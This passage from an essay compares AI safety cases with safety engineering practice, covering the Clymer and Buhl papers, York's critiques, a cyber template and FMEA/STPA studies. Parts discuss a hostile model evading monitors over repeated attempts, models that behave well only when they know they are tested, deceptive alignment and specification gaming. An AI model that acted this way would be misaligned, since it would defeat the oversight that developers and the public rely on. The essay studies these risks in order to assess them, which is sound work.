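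"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes its framework as modelled on traditional methods such as FMEA, but the order of its steps is closer to STPA, because FMEA starts from a system's parts and the framework starts from the outcomes to avoid. A developer describes what it wants to deploy and where, then lists unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting and divides the models, software and staff into subsystems. It then estimates the risk that any one subsystem could cause a listed outcome, and finally the risk that several could do so together.

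Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it.
- **Control:** the model might be able to cause one if left unrestricted, but the developer's safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.
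- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human decision-makers judges the model to be safe.

One analogy compares the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, is in jail, or is firmly committed to obeying the law. Under deference, the owner takes a security manager's word that the diamond is safe.

They expected developers to move through these arguments in order as models improved. Tests for dangerous capabilities could support a strong inability argument in 2024, but a model able to do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of those capabilities. They rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got top marks on all three.

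The paper also calculates the chance that a hostile model causes a disaster through repeated attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets caught with probability c, and otherwise fails unnoticed, so the model can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model succeeds before being caught is s/(s + c). If 1% of attempts succeed and monitors catch 19%, that chance is 5%. The attempts are not really independent, since a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggested giving the model some practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

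### From one paper to international reports

In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and three colleagues at GovAI argued to policymakers for the use of safety cases in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They took their definition from a 2007 British Ministry of Defence standard and relied on the writings of safety engineers, including Tim Kelly, who had written his doctoral thesis on safety cases at York.

They distinguished a safety case, which concerns one system, from a lab's framework, which applies to all of the company's most capable models. A safety case has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just report that the company followed it. For example, it has to explain why a model that stays below a capability threshold is safe enough to release. The labs' policies left out this explanation, as Campos had complained a year earlier.

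The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its staff and collaborators went on to write templates and sketches for particular arguments. One was the control case that Buck Shlegeris worked on, another relied on AI systems debating each other, and a third covered safeguards against misuse.

The safety engineers' influence is easiest to trace in a template from November 2024. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. Its seven authors, three from GovAI and four from the institute, thanked Robin Bloomfield for his comments and took part of their structure from templates for autonomous vehicles that he and others had published in 2021. Heidy Khlaaf, one of the labs' harshest critics, co-wrote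 those earlier templates, so she had helped to write a source for the kind of safety case that alignment researchers were now writing.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the York researchers, both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks refer to this body of research. Anthropic also published three sketches of safety case components for its next safety level, ASL-4, written by Roger Grosse, another of the people Clymer and colleagues had thanked. The companies' wording differed from the engineers'. Google DeepMind described using a safety case to set its target for robust safeguards, and Anthropic proposed an "affirmative case". Khlaaf and Myers West criticised both. When the York paper came out in March 2026, Anthropic had just replaced the policy the paper cites with one that relies heavily on risk reports.

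The two international reports were the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both from 2025. Feakins and colleagues say that both define safety cases by citing the Clymer and Buhl papers. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine learning researcher, is the first author of both, and Campos and Shlegeris are also authors of the *Singapore Consensus*. The names on the *International AI Safety Report* include Deborah Raji and John McDermid, a York safety engineer who has written papers with Ibrahim Habli, one of the three York critics. The list shows that safety engineers had some place in the process, but not who worked on the passage about safety cases.

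Feakins and colleagues found that none of the alignment safety case work they cite had been formally peer reviewed, and attributed this to how fast the field moves. The *International AI Safety Report* came out less than a year after Clymer's paper.

### What the method lost

The 2007 Ministry of Defence standard describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Buhl and colleagues kept the idea of a setting but broadened it. In a footnote, they say that a safety case for frontier AI need not be limited to a specific use, and that the setting will often be a wide release to people who can use the model however they like. They called it virtually impossible to assess every scenario one by one, and thought that more capable models might need separate cases for particular applications, which is close to what Khlaaf wanted.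 Feakins and colleagues pay little attention to this change, though it may be the biggest.

Safety cases came to cover a narrower range of harms. Clymer and colleagues wrote only about catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, though they noted that others might use the term "safety case" for harms like bias. The York researchers ask whether a badly specified goal that a model acquires in training is a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. On the usual definition, the goal is a hazard if it can lead to even minor harm. But a developer who writes safety cases only for catastrophes has no reason to record the goal until it looks catastrophic, and by then it may be harder to fix.

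Safety cases also moved away from numerical limits. Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment as an example of a limit. Buhl and colleagues gave a stricter example, less than one chance in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Testing alone could never support that figure, because n clean tests put the failure rate below only about 3/n, and a developer would need 30 million years of clean operation. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to have qualitative aims instead. A month later Goemans and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Buhl paper, argued only that there was "no unacceptable cyber risk". They thought a number would imply a rigour that nobody yet had, and left it to others to decide how much risk was acceptable.

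Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to start writing safety cases straight away, because the method would improve with practice, but warned that decision-makers shouldn't rely on them until the method was more robust. If nobody dealt with the problems they had identified, a safety case's conclusions could be unreliable and biased, and people could trust them too much.

### Safe because the tests found nothing?

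The main complaint from Feakins and colleagues at York, which they raised in answer to Greenblatt, is that alignment safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. They point out that an airliner is safe to fly because its makers took careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Engineers do test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but that test is one step among many.

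An AI company's safety case that covered a model's whole life could start even before the company chose training data. It might document how managers weighed the dangers of a new kind of model, one that performs better but whose reasoning is hidden, before anyone built it.

Feakins and colleagues cite Clymer's statement that his paper focuses on deployment decisions. They also criticise a 2025 paper from the AI Security Institute, *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, by Benjamin Hilton, Marie Buhl, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving. They welcome its attention to the risk assessment behind a safety case, but object to its plan for separate cases, such as one for pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. They fear that separate cases would miss how choices at one stage affect the next. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments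 about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable models, and suggest instead that a more dangerous model needs a more careful organisation around it.

The York researchers are right about where these papers put their emphasis, but the papers contain more than the criticism suggests. Clymer and colleagues wanted auditors to monitor every system after release and revoke its certificate at once if the case for it failed. Buhl and colleagues spent a page on the whole life of a system. They wrote that a developer should sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the data, keep records along the way, and check after release whether each safeguard works as often as the case claims. The York researchers credit Buhl and colleagues with a brief discussion of this.

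How much a model's history matters depends on the safety argument. If thorough tests show that a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack, knowing how its makers trained it adds little. History matters much more when a lab argues that a model is trustworthy. A model that can recognise tests may behave well only while it is being tested, so running more tests doesn't solve the problem. Records of what the lab trained the model on and what it rewarded may be better evidence, because they don't depend on how the model behaves when it knows someone is watching. This is a stronger reason for York's demand than the comparison with aircraft, and alignment researchers already admit that they can't make the trustworthiness argument well.

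### Fixed rules and risk cases

Clymer and colleagues suggested turning parts of safety cases into hard standards, fixed requirements that leave little to judgment. Their model was a rule that an aircraft's navigation system must locate it to within ten nautical miles with a stated reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of a safety case, because a fixed rule takes away the operator's freedom to decide how to meet a goal. British regulators who use safety cases set the goal and leave the method to the operator, and the case changes as the system does.

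Clymer and colleagues were inconsistent about how widely to use hard standards. They recommended them "where appropriate" in their summary, but "to the greatest extent possible" in their detailed discussion. York's is a fair criticism of the second wording. Either way, they also wanted to keep reviewing whole safety cases, and wanted each rule to come with the argument behind it. Buhl and colleagues went further in one respect, suggesting that regulators could replace safety cases with precise rules for older kinds of model as the most advanced ones moved ahead.

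Feakins and colleagues want some fixed rules themselves. They call for AI standards with required integrity levels, like ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical systems. They mention long-standing doubts about such levels but still think these standards would help developers make their safety work clearer. The two groups therefore disagree more about when to fix a requirement and how much to fix than about whether to have any.

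The dispute about risk cases arises partly because two different proposals share the name. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. The York researchers reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that Clymer's paper gave the idea little space. The *International AI Safety Report* has since cited the recommendation.

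The ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's new name for the safety case. Clymer and colleagues cited his proposal but instead suggested a second document in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. The two sides would exchange arguments several times and meet in person, "essentially putting AI systems 'on trial'". Regulators would pay for the opposing side, so that at least as much expert effort went into finding faults as into defending the system. This proposal addresses the confirmation bias that Leveson described, and the ministry's decision about a name is not evidence against it. The York researchers would have a stronger objection if they asked whether anybody has tried it, because Clymer and colleagues cite only a loose parallel, the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration in public meetings.

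Feakins and colleagues also think a "national security safety case", an idea from Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, would surprise safety engineers, because safety and security cases developed separately and attempts to combine them have run into practical problems. Shlegeris had used much the same history to argue that safety cases might not suit AI at all.

### One claim, repaired

York's most technical criticism concerns the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues used a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which an argument explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. They split cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which depend on AI in ways nobody has yet seen.

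For conventional attacks, the developer first picks the easiest ways the model could do serious harm, such as helping an engineer with no security training find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. It then tests the model on hacking puzzles that stand in for this task. Finally, it argues that the model doesn't raise such a person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and that the testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker would.

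Nobody can write puzzles for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template handles those differently. As Feakins and colleagues quote it, the claim and its support look like this:

In this safety case, the claim is "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack," and the evidence is adequate monitoring of the model's use and of new threats, a procedure for revising the safety case if monitoring finds something, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

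The York researchers object that the evidence is placed directly under the claim, with no argument connecting the two. This matters because the evidence doesn't support the claim. The three pieces of evidence could show at most that the developer would limit the damage from a new kind of attack. Similarly, a town with a good fire brigade still has a risk of fire, but the brigade may put a fire out before it spreads.

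Neither group wrote a corrected version. One that met the objection might read:

A safety case for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers might claim that novel attacks using the model will not do more harm than an agreed limit. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer would argue that it can detect an attack and withdraw the model before the harm exceeds the limit, and that withdrawing the model will stop the harm. It would need to show that it will detect a new kind of attack within 24 hours, that a named manager will decide to withdraw the model within another 12, and that staff will shut it down within one more. The evidence for detection would be trials in which testers stage unfamiliar attacks without warning the monitoring staff, and the evidence for withdrawal would be the manager's written authority and the results of unannounced drills.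 The developer would also need to show that no new attack will exceed the limit within those 37 hours, based on the speed of the fastest past attacks and the estimates of outside experts. Finally, it would need to show that attackers can't continue without the model, by testing whether tools built with its help still work after it has gone.

The times are invented, but real ones would have to add up in the same way. The repaired version is easier to attack. Subclaim 3 is about attacks that don't exist yet, so past attacks are a poor guide. Subclaim 4 will often be false, because a malicious program keeps running even if the model that helped write it is no longer available. A reviewer could now ask the developer about either subclaim, and might reasonably conclude that the claim fails.

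Goemans and colleagues had noticed some of these problems. They used the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence, and listed two for this claim. Attacks might do harm faster than monitors could respond, especially if the developer had released the model for anyone to copy, and a company would have strong incentives not to shut down its own product. They said a full safety case would have to deal with both. The York researchers are right that an argument is missing, but their short criticism doesn't mention these defeaters, which Goemans and colleagues had openly acknowledged as weaknesses in the template.

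### York's own example

To show what they would do instead, Feakins and colleagues drew a short safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram common in British safety cases. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that, it covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment (much the same as scheming) and the model gaining the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, it makes separate claims about the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and puts evidence under each claim.

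The layout helps readers see what a developer has left out. If a lab relied entirely on filters that block dangerous answers, it would have nothing to put in the development section. A reviewer would then ask why it hadn't dealt with the training data.

The evidence is less convincing because it comes from published research on frontier AI safety, including Anthropic's work on filtering training data and blocking jailbreaks, and even one of the alignment safety case sketches. Such research can show that a method worked on some model, but not that a particular company's system is safe. Feakins and colleagues call their example a basic argument and plan to develop it, so it is at about the same stage as the sketches they criticise.

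The York researchers also work through how a developer might reduce the weapons risk. The training data contain too much dangerous knowledge to remove completely, so the developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the risk may then accept what remains. Their example of a remaining risk is that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter users.

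But sycophancy is a side effect of the safeguard. The remaining risk from the original hazard is that somebody still gets help with a weapon, and the example doesn't estimate that risk or specify how low it would have to be. The York researchers know that a limit is missing, and they describe setting safety requirements as one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases, because AI has no established standards from which to derive them.

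### How a misreading may have started

Feakins and colleagues think the narrow version of the safety case has already misled other researchers. Their example is *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Dillon Bowen, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy, who wanted companies to publish a model's test results from both before and after adding safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argued that safety cases wouldn't ensure this. Under British military standards from 1997, they wrote, "safety evaluations only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", so a developer could make its argument either before or after adding safeguards and then stop testing.

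The York researchers call this a straw man. Safety engineers keep assessing a system after release, and Tim Kelly was already complaining in 2008 about safety cases that sat on a shelf. The researchers say it is "feasible" that Bowen and colleagues got the wrong idea from alignment safety cases, which cover little of the rest of a system's life. They offer no direct evidence for this, and they acknowledge that Bowen and colleagues may have meant the engineers' own version.

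The explanation is still plausible, because in Clymer's scheme a developer who can show that a model is too weak to do harm doesn't need to show that the safeguards work. A reader could easily conclude that one good argument is enough, even though Clymer and colleagues also asked for continuous monitoring.

Another possible explanation, less comfortable for the engineers, is that Bowen and colleagues were describing what safety cases sometimes became. They cited the military standard itself, and some military safety cases were written once and then ignored. Kelly complained about this in 2008, and the Nimrod's crews had barely heard of their aircraft's safety case. The York researchers are right about what a safety case is supposed to be, but they support their rebuttal with a 2024 Ministry of Defence code on weapons and explosives, which can't show what the ministry required in 1997.

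### Does the reason for using safety cases collapse?

The York researchers say that Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justify safety cases for AI by pointing out that dangerous industries use them. Their main objection is that this is a good reason only if those industries' methods carry over to AI. If none do, they say, the industries' experience is irrelevant, and alignment researchers should find another name for presenting evidence at the time of release.

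Alignment researchers don't meet this strict condition. They did carry over some methods. Clymer and colleagues used Goal Structuring Notation, Goemans and colleagues adapted Bloomfield's templates, and Buhl and colleagues recommended that independent reviewers check each case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the tests in this literature are rigorous. They can show at most that alignment researchers left out important parts, above all the work that engineers do before there is anything to test.

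The conclusion could survive even if nothing had carried over, because Buhl and colleagues gave reasons that don't depend on the nuclear industry. Writing out an argument may reveal a missing step. If a safeguard stops working, a reader can trace which claims depended on it. People who disagree can find the exact point where they disagree. Buhl and colleagues also thought safety cases suited AI because regulators don't yet know enough to write good rules, and because only a few companies, with most of the expertise and plenty of money, would have to produce them.

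Some of these benefits depend more on industry practice than they appear to, because Buhl and colleagues support several of them with studies of how safety cases work in other industries. Greenblatt's worry that writing a safety case biases its author applies to any document that argues for safety. Buhl and colleagues concede, as Habli does, that safety cases have no proven record, so neither side can appeal to one.

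AI safety cases would lose the authority they borrow from other industries. A minister who hears that a company has written a safety case, "as in aviation", may picture years of work that began with the design, when the company has only summarised its tests. Khlaaf made the same complaint about red teaming. A different name would avoid this misunderstanding, and Clymer now recommends using one in the United States, though for political reasons.

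The cyber template is some evidence that a written argument is useful even in its reduced form. Feakins and colleagues were able to find a gap in the reasoning because Goemans and colleagues had numbered their claims and linked each one to its evidence. If a company had only listed monitoring among its precautions in a system card, the York researchers would have had no claim to criticize.

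## How closed is machine learning to safety engineering?

Many of the engineers' criticisms imply that people who build AI models know little about safety engineering and don't want to learn it. The evidence on this comes from interviews, trials of the engineers' methods, counts of published papers and the testimony of people who know both fields. Staff who don't use a method aren't necessarily closed to it, since they may never have heard of it or their employer may give them no time for it.

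### Thirty people hear about FMEA and STPA

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer before ChatGPT came out. All worked on what the team called the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination against a group of users. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. None was an expert in safety engineering.

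Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked how the participant currently looked for risks, then spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. After each introduction, the participant spent about ten minutes reacting to the method and imagining how they would use it on a system they had already assessed. The interviewer alternated which method came first so that the order wouldn't favour either one.

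Most participants improvised their current work. They had no shared definition of risk. A product manager said sociologists tended to think about harm, while engineers tended to think about failure. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but participants said a voluntary review reaches only some of the teams that need it.

Participants liked the structure of both methods. One research scientist thought that listing the ways a system could fail, with causes and remedies, would be really useful, and that nobody had formalised this well for machine learning. Participants liked STPA because it starts from the people who might be hurt and what they stand to lose, and shows a model together with the teams and other software around it. Many wanted to use the methods earlier in development.

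Participants' objections were partly about their employers. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new kind of person and change what they reward. Product teams earn credit for launches and research teams for publications, and someone who finds a risk can slow down both. An ethics analyst pointed out that the work brings in no revenue and may delay a launch. Staff who find a problem may have no power to fix it. STPA looked harder to introduce than FMEA because it needs more teams to cooperate and its ideas were less familiar. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

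Other objections were about the methods. An FMEA starts from a list of parts or functions, but one researcher said that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries. It also requires an estimate of how likely each failure is, and another researcher said that for some social harms nobody can tell whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%. STPA requires a diagram of who controls what, and a third researcher had found it very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of their whole system. An ethicist worried that reducing social life to commands and feedback would leave out too much. Participants also doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined use, such as a large language model.

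Khlaaf shares these last objections, about failure rates and about models with no defined use, so they don't come from ignorance of safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues likewise say that an FMEA or STPA done for one setting may not be valid in another.

The participants' welcome is limited evidence that the field is open to safety engineering, because their job was to find harms and the interviewers had recruited many of them through their own professional networks. Only two participants designed and developed systems themselves, so the study provides little evidence of how the people who train models would react. Its evidence about obstacles is better because participants were describing how their own employers work, although confidentiality limited what some of them could say.

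Martelaro and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight practitioners and were more critical of the tools. According to Rismani and colleagues' summary, they found that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning systems. But Martelaro and colleagues also blamed poor incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate how much work a robust system takes, so both studies hold the companies partly responsible.

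The obstacles seem to have lasted. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), interview studies show that practitioners hesitate to add hazard analysis to agile development, where teams build in short cycles and change their plans as they learn. They say they would need better incentives, more resources and managers who understand and support the analysis.

Product developers who build on other companies' models may be closer to engineering than critics of the field's insularity suggest. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked such developers broad questions about "AI safety", and they consistently took the term to mean particular failures in their own products, such as invented facts, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could list all of these. A system safety engineer would want to add dangers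 that arise when nothing has failed, but these developers already think about faults and how to reduce them.

### Six analyses of an image generator

Rismani and several of the same colleagues then tried the methods themselves on text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2023). Their example was a filmmaker who uses such a model to sketch scenes for a client's video. They drew on published documents, workshops with 15 professional artists, and interviews with eight people who had built, evaluated or released these models. Four of the six authors worked at Google Research.

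The researchers looked at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters that block unsuitable requests and pictures, and the artist's use of the finished product. They ran both an FMEA and an STPA on each stage without adapting the methods to ethical risks. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

In safety engineers' failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how likely its cause is and how hard it is to detect. The analyst multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and teams deal with the highest numbers first. This ranking can mislead anyone who worries about rare disasters. A catastrophic failure that is very unlikely and fairly easy to detect might score 20 (10 × 1 × 2), the same as a trivial failure that happens more often (2 × 5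 × 2).

In the FMEA, the team found that a filter meant to remove non-English text may also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The finished model then can't draw what those words refer to, and artists from those groups may find it useless. The team hadn't seen anyone discuss this problem, although many of the other failures on their lists were already known.

Using STPA, the researchers found the same problem and others involving the staff. The ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images, and so might set the wrong limits for the image model. Neither danger would show up in a test of the model. Across the three stages, the researchers listed 47 failure modes in the FMEAs and 47 unsafe control actions in the STPAs.

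A long list doesn't show that a method is good at finding danger. The researchers compared their results with published work, but not with what a product team could have listed in the same time without either method. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They had to assume some details, such as the product having exactly two filters, and they couldn't find a way to divide up the model itself. They called the work a proof of concept and said that expert safety engineers and the models' developers would improve it.

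Still, researchers at a large AI company spent many hours on the engineers' methods and published the results. That counts against the idea that the whole field is closed, but the researchers didn't report that any product team had adopted the methods.

Later attempts have also stayed close to research. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI systems. It applied STPA to three real cases, tested the guideline on students in a graduate course on responsible AI, and concluded that the steps "apply readily" to AI. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found that its analysis quickly became unmanageable, especially once it went beyond the severe losses that safety engineers traditionally consider.

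Both could be right. An STPA grows with the number of losses the analyst wants to prevent. For a level crossing, these might be deaths, injuries and damaged trains. For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues included loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, each of which adds hazards and ways for a command to be unsafe. A lab that limited its analysis to catastrophes would have a shorter list, but it would miss many of the harms that Khlaaf and Raji care about. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* suggests using language models to do some of the work, but warns that developers with no safety training may then do a more superficial analysis.

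### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

The charge of insularity does not fit OpenAI's early work on Codex well. Codex was a language model for writing computer code that OpenAI planned to offer to outside programmers. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how the company assessed Codex's dangers. Khlaaf, who later became one of the labs' harshest critics, did the work while at OpenAI, and her four co-authors were OpenAI staff.

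"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" starts by measuring what Codex could do. It acknowledges that this might seem counter-intuitive, since a risk assessment normally comes first. But traditional assessments assume that engineers already know what a system can do and how it fails, as they do with the barrier motor at a level crossing, and nobody knew this about language models.

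The tests drew on the study of formal specifications, which are descriptions of what a program must do, precise enough for mathematical proof. Codex did fairly well when a task involved two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It wrote poor code for programs that run several processes at once, and it could not handle requirements for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

They then listed sources of hazards under six headings, including the uses people might make of the model, its failure to follow users' intentions, its design, legal oversight and economic effects. They graded each hazard's severity and probability on the scales that Khlaaf later reused in her own method. At OpenAI, each combination also came with a decision:

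| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| Major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept after review |
| Minor | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

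"Stop" here means that the risk is unacceptable and the company must halt operations and fix the problem immediately. When a programmer asks Codex to extend a program that already has a bug, Codex may copy the programmer's bad habits and add more bugs. Khlaaf and colleagues graded this hazard critical and probable, which falls in a "stop" box. They proposed checking the output with security tools, training the model to avoid malicious suggestions and documenting its limits, which they expected to reduce the probability to occasional. Senior managers would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

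Another hazard was that someone might use Codex to build part of a weapon, though the model couldn't yet do this beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. They graded this hazard catastrophic but improbable. The proposed controls, which limited how often people could use the model and how much linked code it could write, lowered the severity from catastrophic to major and left the probability the same. This is strange because such limits make a weapon harder to build but don't make a finished weapon less deadly. One explanation is that the hazard was already in the lowest probability category, so a team that wanted to show some improvement could only lower the severity.

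The example also shows how much the table relies on judgment. Khlaaf and colleagues said that numbers weren't always available, so they described the probabilities in words, based on the capability tests. To choose among safeguards, they recommended the British principle of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and they wanted people from safety, policy, security, engineering and law to do the assessment together.

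Influence went both ways in this project. OpenAI's staff accepted hazard lists, severity grades and the idea that some combinations require stopping. The safety engineer accepted that the work has to start with what a language model can do. The labs' later frameworks also start there, but they use capability results mostly to determine which safeguards the lab must add, whereas the 2022 project used them to estimate how likely a particular hazard was.

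One paper about one product can't show that OpenAI kept using the method. If the company had built it into its system cards, each hazard would probably appear with a grade before and after the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't specify how probable a disaster must be before the company has to stop. The 2022 table did set a threshold, though only in words. A hazard that could kill someone was unacceptable if it was "occasional" or more likely.

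### What counts of papers can measure

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked for openness to safety engineering in published research. They thought public discussion had come to treat AI safety as mainly about existential risk and had lost sight of decades of engineering work on making AI systems reliable. They worried that this would put off researchers who care about safety but don't fear existential risk, and would lead people who doubt the predictions of it to resist safety measures.

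They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, dropping papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a clear motive or applied only to a very particular field.

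The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, which can make a model misclassify its inputs. It accounted for 110 of the recorded risks, or 23%. Undesirable behaviour, the category that includes arguments about superintelligence and agents that resist correction, accounted for 20, or 4%. Of the 383 papers, 115 developed and tested algorithms and another 86 trained simulated agents. Only seven tested physical systems in the real world.

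Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety work. They compare research on noisy data with engineers' concern for reliability, and simulated agents with flight simulators. Their review does show that much of the peer-reviewed research on AI safety has little to do with extinction. But these similarities don't show that the two fields are in contact. Researchers can make a classifier more robust without having read anything by a safety engineer, and the review didn't count how often they had.

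The figures could even support the engineers' complaint. Leveson, Dobbe and Khlaaf say that a reliable component doesn't make a safe system, and the largest group of papers is about making components reliable. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out work that applied to only one field, which probably excluded some of the research on cars, aircraft and medical devices, where safety engineers are most likely to take part. They also acknowledge leaving out most preprints and the online forums where many alignment researchers publish. So their review can't show how alignment researchers treat safety engineering, though it does show that these researchers are only part of the field.

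*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures contact between researchers by co-authorship, because co-authors have to engage with each other's work, while a citation may be only a passing mention. The study covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of the collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics.

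That is good evidence of a division inside AI research, but safety engineering wasn't one of the groups. The method would also tend to miss engineers. The researchers dropped everyone who had written only one paper in the set, to keep the network from becoming too sparse to analyse, which left 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total. A safety engineer who had joined a machine learning team for a single paper would be dropped. Co-authorship also doesn't show when one field borrows from another, as alignment researchers did when they used engineers' notation and templates in their own safety cases.

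A more recent survey, reported in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), asked AI safety and ethics experts about research on people, such as studies of how users behave. The experts generally agreed that such research was valuable and underused, but those with technical backgrounds rated its methods as less useful and collaborated less with other disciplines. Although the survey didn't ask about safety engineering, a system safety analysis has to include people, as Mylius's did. Researchers who see less use in studying people might also see less use in that part of the analysis.

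Alignment researchers, especially those with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, have received closer study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks that shared a jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and they saw a danger of groupthink. This suggests why an engineer with no reputation there might struggle to get a hearing, but it isn't evidence that the community turned engineers away.

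### An engineer with a foot in both fields

In 2026 a practising systems safety engineer wrote about the gap between machine learning and safety engineering on an online forum for effective altruists. The engineer had designed safety cases and attended police-led investigations of failure sites, now worked mostly on autonomous machines, and took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The engineer had talked with some AI organisations and reported that they always kept a "serious scepticism" that system safety applied to their work, and a preference for the usual techniques of computer science.

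The engineer was almost as critical of the safety profession. The engineer thought many of its members underestimated how new the problems of alignment were and assumed that their existing frameworks would transfer easily, while many others denied that AI risk was a problem at all. In the engineer's view, AI safety researchers were right that the frameworks would not transfer easily, but some of them then dismissed everything the profession knew about assurance and about managing people and organisations.

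The post gave a good example of what the two fields share. Someone who writes requirements for an autonomous machine has to assume it will take every instruction in the narrowest and least convenient way, because it won't observe even obvious limits unless someone writes them down. Alignment researchers worry about the same problem, which they call "specification gaming", where an AI system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. The engineer had seen it happen with physical machines and thought the two fields differed mostly in their language.

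This account comes from someone who knows both fields, but the engineer didn't name the organisations or say how many there were, what the engineer proposed or how they replied. The sceptics may have been lab staff or people at small research groups. They may also have had good reasons, since Shlegeris doubted the methods too and explained why. The engineer allowed for this, asking whether the methods really failed to scale, whether engineers had explained them badly, or whether people in AI still thought of safety as testing what models can do.

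The engineer also went too far in saying that, as far as they and their peers knew, nobody used these approaches in AI safety in any meaningful way. OpenAI had used hazard analysis on Codex, and researchers had been writing safety cases for AI models since 2024. The claim is more useful as evidence that little of this work had reached working engineers, or that they thought little of it counted.

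The criticism of the engineer's own profession fits some critics better than others. Neither McDermid and colleagues nor Khlaaf assumed that everything would transfer. But Khlaaf and Myers West call the catastrophes that labs warn about speculative, which puts them closer to the engineers who deny the risk.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

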